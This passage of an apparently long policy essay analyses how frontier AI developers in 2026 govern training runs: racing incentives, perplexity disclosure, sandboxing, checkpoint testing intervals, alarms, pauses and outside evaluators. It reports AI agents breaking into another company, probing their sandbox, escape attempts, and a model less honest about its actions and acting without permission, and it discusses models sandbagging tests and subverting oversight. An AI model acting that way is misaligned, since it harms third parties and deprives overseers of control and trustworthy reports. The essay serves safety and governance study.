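The body's reported tasks centre on testing before release and on incidents, so it might never hear about a planned run. It also wouldn't cover every company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A standard that binds only three companies would still leave them a reason to race if they feared a competitor outside it.

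### Does publishing progress calm rivals?

On 22 November, Pachocki published figures that companies normally guard. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well each of its models since GPT-3.5 predicts text, measured as log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens this is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent between the first score and the last.

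Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better way to monitor models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, backs the idea and argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It also says the September pause in training came at "a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

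The figures could reassure a rival that had imagined OpenAI to be far ahead. But they also show steep progress during 2026, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from them a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. A company that is behind has learned from this that it needs to hurry. Pachocki has also given rivals a target by naming the range where he expects new abilities, though he meant it as a place to stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

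The race models suggest that public knowledge of capabilities is fairly safe as long as a small lead doesn't decide the race. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If he is right, small leads will matter more, and publishing the scores will become more dangerous around the time a shared limit would be most useful.

Nobody has yet reported a rival changing its plans because of the scores. Eight days after the scores appeared, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next pretraining run from November to January to improve its security and alignment, but he did not present this as a response to OpenAI. Rivals could conclude from the announcement that they have room to slow down, but they also learn roughly how long they have to catch up. The announcement would be more likely to calm them if they had promised a similar delay in return.

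### How anyone could check

Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies partly because each company's software splits text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, the one that splits it into 250 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but only if both companies used the same text. OpenAI reports its scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. An independent evaluator could instead keep a secret set of texts and test each company's models on it inside the company.

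Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would miss gains made after pretraining. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores though almost three years separate them, so a limit on perplexity would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in between. Such a limit would also give the developers it constrained a strong incentive to focus on RL.

Besides checking scores, evaluators inside the companies could read the cluster's records to see when a run began and how much computing power it used, and look at who uses a new model and for what. Amodei considers these evaluators the key to verifying any commitment, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Zvi finds that the companies have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

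Verification can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose a company values racing alone at 4, slowing down together at 3, racing together at 1 and slowing down alone at 0. Without an agreement, it races. Now suppose both companies agree to slow down, and evaluators have a chance q of catching a cheat early enough for the other company to start racing again. If the other company keeps the agreement, keeping it is worth 3 and cheating is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, so cheating is the worse choice once q is above one third. If racing alone were worth 10, evaluators would have to catch about 78 percent of cheats. These payoffs are invented, but inspection has to be stricter when a company gains more from racing alone.

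Amodei's November proposal includes a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will still use the model for security and safety research during the trial. That exception would make the wait harder to inspect than some other commitments, because an evaluator would have to decide whether, for example, a better method of monitoring training also makes the next model stronger.

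### The US government's objections

President Donald Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China close the gap, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

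Trump's argument has some force against a slowdown that binds only American companies. In response, Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful. This might work for a while, but it makes his third step harder, since China would have to cooperate with a plan designed to keep it behind.

The government objects to some controls but has imposed or backed others. In the summer of 2026 it restricted several finished models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In September the White House backed a voluntary safety accord that supports steps similar to Amodei's independent evaluators. It also agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

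These measures leave the decision to start a run with the companies. Restrictions on release may even lengthen the time a dangerous model spends in internal use, where the law requires the least disclosure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asks for legislation because he doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough. His proposal would let authorities block training as well as release, but they could block a training run in time only if companies had to report it before it began.

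## Checks before and during a training run

For now, the developer that wants a model also decides whether it is safe to train. Before a run, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, secures its own systems and decides whether to start. During the run, it tests checkpoints, responds to alarms and decides whether to continue. Nearly all of these checks address theft or escape, and few address racing. Because each check takes time, a developer with a close rival has a reason to skimp on all of them.

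### Rules for training and rules for release

Companies have usually written more detailed rules for release than for training. In an early comparison of policies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, METR found that all three set conditions for halting development as well as release, and that the companies typically planned to test models during training, before release and after release. Their rules have since become less similar.

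Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. The framework also requires strong security for a High model's weights during development, so theft is the main threat it covers while such a model is in training. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), based on the Preparedness Framework, to meet Californian and European law. The newer framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might evade oversight, so it adds little for models in training.

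Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to continue training a model only if it could contain it. The July 2026 version sets out security plans for models of different abilities but no longer promises to pause training. Anthropic now seems to decide more of its training restrictions case by case, such as the delay to its next pretraining run and the trial waiting period before a new model may help improve its successors. It also began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar step.

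The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a safety case review before the external launch of any model that had reached a dangerous level of ability. It also called for these reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Under this framework, only periodic tests and security for the weights covered the training run itself.

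Of the three, OpenAI therefore has the most detailed published rules for training. It wrote most of them after its own agents had broken into another company.

### Forecasting abilities and securing the systems

Developers usually forecast a model's abilities by training smaller models, measuring how they improve with computing power, and extending the trend. This works much better for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, than for particular skills. OpenAI's chief scientist could name the scores at which he expects transformative abilities, but he couldn't say what those abilities would be.

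A forecast should therefore be a range. Suppose a developer expects a dangerous skill to appear at 4 times the compute of its last model, and its past forecasts have been wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. The skill could then appear anywhere between 2 and 8 times the last model's compute. A run due to stop at 3 times may develop the skill even though the central forecast is 4, so the developer should secure the run as if it will. This matters most for theft, because good security takes months to build and a thief may want the first useful checkpoint.

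A model's behavior is harder to forecast than its capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A forecast that assumed each model would behave at least as well as the last would have been wrong. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL, so it may have lost only the training that came after pretraining.

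Securing the systems addresses theft and escape through software. Containment matters especially at this stage because the model may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

The separation is incomplete because OpenAI kept some connections for measurements, logs and logins after the July break-in. When it set agents to attack its defences, they found that almost every one of these services had vulnerabilities that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since repaired software and tightened the network, but a safety case that rests on "no internet access" still depends on how well staff maintain the remaining connections.

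Disconnecting a cluster from the internet is also harder than it sounds. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer explained in September that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI's arrangement is less drastic, so it is more practical, but more can go wrong with it.

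OpenAI intends to keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* observed that the company did not describe those improvements. If a company sets no test in advance and a rival is close behind, it can more easily persuade itself that it has met the condition.

### The decision to start

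Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define them in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes training and fine-tuning. A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release because the finished model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, so much of the evidence has to come from earlier, weaker models.

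The guidelines for RL runs that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 combine technical evidence with rules about who decides:

- People and AI agents review the training tasks, so that the run doesn't reward cheating.
- Tests measure the model's alignment and whether it recognises that it is being tested, with results that would block the run set in advance.
- Staff attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, using checkpoints from frontier runs, and keep records that nobody can alter.
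- Dissenters put their case in writing, in the form of a pre-mortem, which assumes that the run has gone badly and explains how.
- Several senior managers review the case, and each can veto the run.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and staff can return it to an earlier state.

The reviewers include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and incident response, and OpenAI proposes to count this in their performance reviews. Developers should be able to trace where else they used a misaligned model, such as to grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

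Individual vetoes are better than a vote, in which two managers who want the model could overrule the head of safety. But three executives of one company face the same deadlines and answer to the same shareholders. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that a single level of management doesn't hold all the power. He would also count an attempt to escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That seems right, because the number of successful escapes depends more on the strength of the sandbox than on the model's tendency to try.

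The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only RL training. A developer could therefore follow them fully and still have a pretrained checkpoint stolen before RL began, or have the model escape once staff started using it. The guidelines concern what a model might do, and Zvi's outline of them includes nothing about how rivals might react.

People also disagree about what the case has to prove. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Zvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that RL must go ahead and that it will try to keep incidents few. He wants the company to guarantee first that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and to treat the difficulty of doing so as its own problem. Zvi thinks some interference may be acceptable if the developer could pay for the worst outcome and does pay, but not if the possible damage has no limit. By that standard, a run with a weak model needs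 only modest evidence, while a run with a model rated Critical at hacking needs something close to Heelan's guarantee.

OpenAI has begun to apply the guidelines. In October it said that the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed now include large-scale attacks on its own containment, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

### How far apart to test

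Once a run starts, its developer learns about new abilities only by testing checkpoints. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for testing at least every time effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

Suppose a model was last tested after 1 unit of training compute and crosses a danger level at 1.5 units. If the next test is at 2 units, the model will have trained for 0.5 units past the danger level before the test detects it, compared with 2.5 units, five times as much, if the next test is at 4 units.

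| Next test at | Further compute before the test finds a level crossed at 1.5 | Longest possible delay | Tests over a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the last | 0.5 units | 1 unit | 6 |
| 4 times the last | 2.5 units | 3 units | 3 |
| 6 times the last | 4.5 units | 5 units | 3, counting one at the end |

If the first unit took 30 days and the cluster keeps the same speed, the delay is 15 days with a test at 2 units and 75 days with a test at 4. A developer that saves a checkpoint every four hours would have saved 90 dangerous checkpoints in the first case and 450 in the second, all stored under security meant for a weaker model.

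Abilities can also emerge fully between one test and the next. Researchers found that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt emerged fully over about a fivefold increase in compute. A developer who tests at every sixfold increase could see no sign of such an ability in one test and the full ability in the next.

Frequent tests can delay training. If each one stops the run for three days, six tests add 18 days and three add nine. The developer can instead test a copy while training continues, but the model will have changed by the time the results arrive.

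During RL, compute is a poor guide to when to test, because a model can learn to use tools well with much less compute than pretraining took. For this reason, Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning. Developers should also retest whenever they give the model a new tool or wider access.

### Acting at the Critical threshold or before it

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Zvi argued in 2023 that training should stop before that point.

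The case for waiting until a model reaches the threshold is reasonable, but it assumes that the developer knows when this happens. Tests can show that a model has reached a threshold, whereas "nearly Critical" needs its own definition, which people would also dispute. A model below the threshold should by definition be unable to do the harm in question, so strict controls at that stage use money and research time for little gain. But the developer doesn't know between tests whether the model has reached the threshold, and a thief may take a dangerous checkpoint during those weeks. A model that is good at undermining safeguards might also deliberately do badly on the test.

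Frequent tests make it practical to act before a model reaches the danger level, because the warning doesn't have to come as early. If a developer tests at every doubling of compute, the last test before the danger level happens at no less than half the compute at which the model crosses it. If the model reaches the warning level by that halfway point, a test will always detect it in time. With tests at every fourfold increase, the model has to reach the warning level by a quarter of the compute. A model at that stage resembles the dangerous one much less, so the developer would have to stop on weaker evidence or accept many false alarms.

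OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra before it formally designated the model as Critical in cybersecurity. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical abilities and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. By 18 August it required its strictest security for work involving Astra. It made the designation on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI thus treated a plausible suspicion as enough reason to act, which goes beyond what its framework requires and is closer to Zvi's position. It should add this practice to the framework, because a company can drop a practice more quietly than a written rule.

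Even an early trigger at Critical might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents in July were running on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that rating. Developers need to check the sandbox itself as well as use capability thresholds.

### Alarms and the pauses of 2026

An alert is useful only if someone is required to act on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules under which the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike in June, when on-call staff let a test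 continue after an alert.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent more computing power, though this varies widely between kinds of work.

By 18 November OpenAI had tightened its response. Work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, compared with about 450,000 in the two and a half hours it took to stop the 20 September run.

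Most of the delay now comes from detection and human judgement. In the hour that the August rule allows, a thief copying at 10 megabytes a second would get 36 gigabytes, less than 4 percent of a terabyte of weights. But an agent needs only seconds to message a stranger or use a stolen password. Alarms with human review therefore work much better against bulk theft than against escape, which is a good reason to make stops automatic when a model reaches the internet.

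OpenAI has halted work on its frontier models several times since July:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools able to reach the internet | Varied, as staff cleared each kind of work separately | A limited way to run code, fairly quickly; much Astra work was still paused on 18 August |
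| Announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training, with wider monitoring |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | No end date given; still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests went ahead in the meantime |
| 20 September | Training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | RL training and internal use, on 1 October, without live internet access |

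Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that the October restart covered both RL training and internal use of frontier models.

OpenAI has described the cost mostly without figures. In August it wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first, since the halt had affected that research too. As a rough estimate, 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $53 million for 11 idle days. The price is an assumption, and many of OpenAI's chips were not idle, because the company was using them to attack its own defences. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved in the September incident and lost time to its rivals.

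These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for a week or two under competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a forecast or a safety case. An incident prompted the September pause. The August pause had two causes, the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence about Astra's abilities, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the second would have been enough alone.

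In its 18 November account, OpenAI said it had made the checks a regular part of development. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

### Who judges the developer

A company that writes and approves its own safety case has a conflict of interest. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees them and can delay a release until the company meets safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported, but that power does not extend to training. The November account adds only that the advisory group "may" review decisions between stages.

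OpenAI's main response is to have outside organisations assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. On 16 November it signed agreements to do this with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight and whether monitoring would reveal such an attempt. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors despite their limited access. Nothing in the published terms lets the assessors stop a training run.

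Employees need to feel safe before they will dissent internally. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped to lead its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, employees who are unsure what the rules allow will write more guarded pre-mortems.

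David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company at about the same time. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks the trouble comes more from a culture of rushing from launch to launch than from any missing rule. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its practices. The record since July supports both statements, because the company has added many safeguards, most of them after a failure.

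The evidence may be thin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two developers could both claim to have sufficiently minimised a risk even if one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the other 1 in a million. The problem is worst when a model reaches a new level of ability, because all the earlier evidence comes from weaker models. In August, OpenAI addressed this by training and testing on a smaller scale before its largest run. That is sensible, but a small run can miss behaviour that appears only in a larger one.

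### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. The company says it would not adjust its requirements lightly and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

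This defence is fairly good for misuse by customers, because OpenAI's restrictions prevent little if criminals can already use an equally dangerous model from another company. It doesn't apply to theft or escape. A second badly guarded model gives thieves another target, and a second badly contained model may break into systems that the first left alone. Read literally, the clause concerns a rival's release and gives OpenAI no reason to relax its precautions during training. OpenAI should state that limit in its next framework.

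Anthropic's change went further because it affected development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replied that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe, which may well be true. But the exception applies when the race is close. A promise to pause would help most then, because the models of racing predict that developers will take the most risk in close races.

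Neither clause has stopped these companies from holding back. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. After OpenAI's September pause, Zvi suggested that Anthropic respond by withholding its next top model until the end of the year unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. He thought Anthropic had a clear lead, and he asked for no public commitment because of the legal risk. This kind of restraint can reduce the pressure to race, but each company has to guess whether the other will also hold back.

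OpenAI's proposal for common standards would remove some of the guesswork, though it leaves open who would enforce them. A shared rule is the only check discussed here that directly changes a rival's reasons to hurry.

### A checklist for one invented run

A hypothetical company plans to train a model with 3 times the compute of its last one, with 60 days of pretraining followed by 30 days of RL with tools. It expects a model to be able to break into well-protected systems unaided at 4 times the last model's compute, but the true figure may be anywhere from 2 to 8 times. It tests a checkpoint at every 25 percent increase in compute, every week during RL, and whenever the model gets a new tool. It has set aside six weeks after training for safety work, and its nearest rival is about three months behind.

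The numbers in the checklist are invented too, but a real checklist needs equally specific numbers, written down before the run starts. Racing is the hardest row to fill in because the company can't inspect its rival. It can only limit what its plan reveals and commit in advance to finishing the safety work.

| Threat | Evidence required before the start | Who decides | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
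| Theft of weights | A register of every copy; hired attackers fail for four weeks to copy out a dummy file the size of the weights | Head of security, with a veto | An unregistered copy, or an unexplained outgoing transfer of more than 10 gigabytes |
| Escape through software | The strongest existing model finds no route out that staff have not repaired; 30,000 trial runs without an escape, which puts the rate below about 1 in 10,000 | Head of safety, with a veto | Any contact with an outside system, automatically; any critical alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes |
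| Escape through people | In drills, staff refuse all 60 planted requests to widen the model's access | Chief scientist and one approver who does not work with the model, each with a veto | Any change to the model's access that lacks a second approval |
| Escape by an unforeseen route | No single account controls the monitor, the network filter and the shutdown switch; a rehearsed shutdown takes under a minute; a written pre-mortem has an answer | All the reviewers above, after hearing an outside evaluator | A test result at the warning level, or behaviour that nobody can explain within a day; staff return to the last tested checkpoint |
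| Racing caused by the plan | Only the regulator and the evaluator outside the company know the dates; a written estimate of how the rival would respond to a leak | The board | The run does not start unless the board commits to the full six weeks of safety work, even if the rival finishes first |
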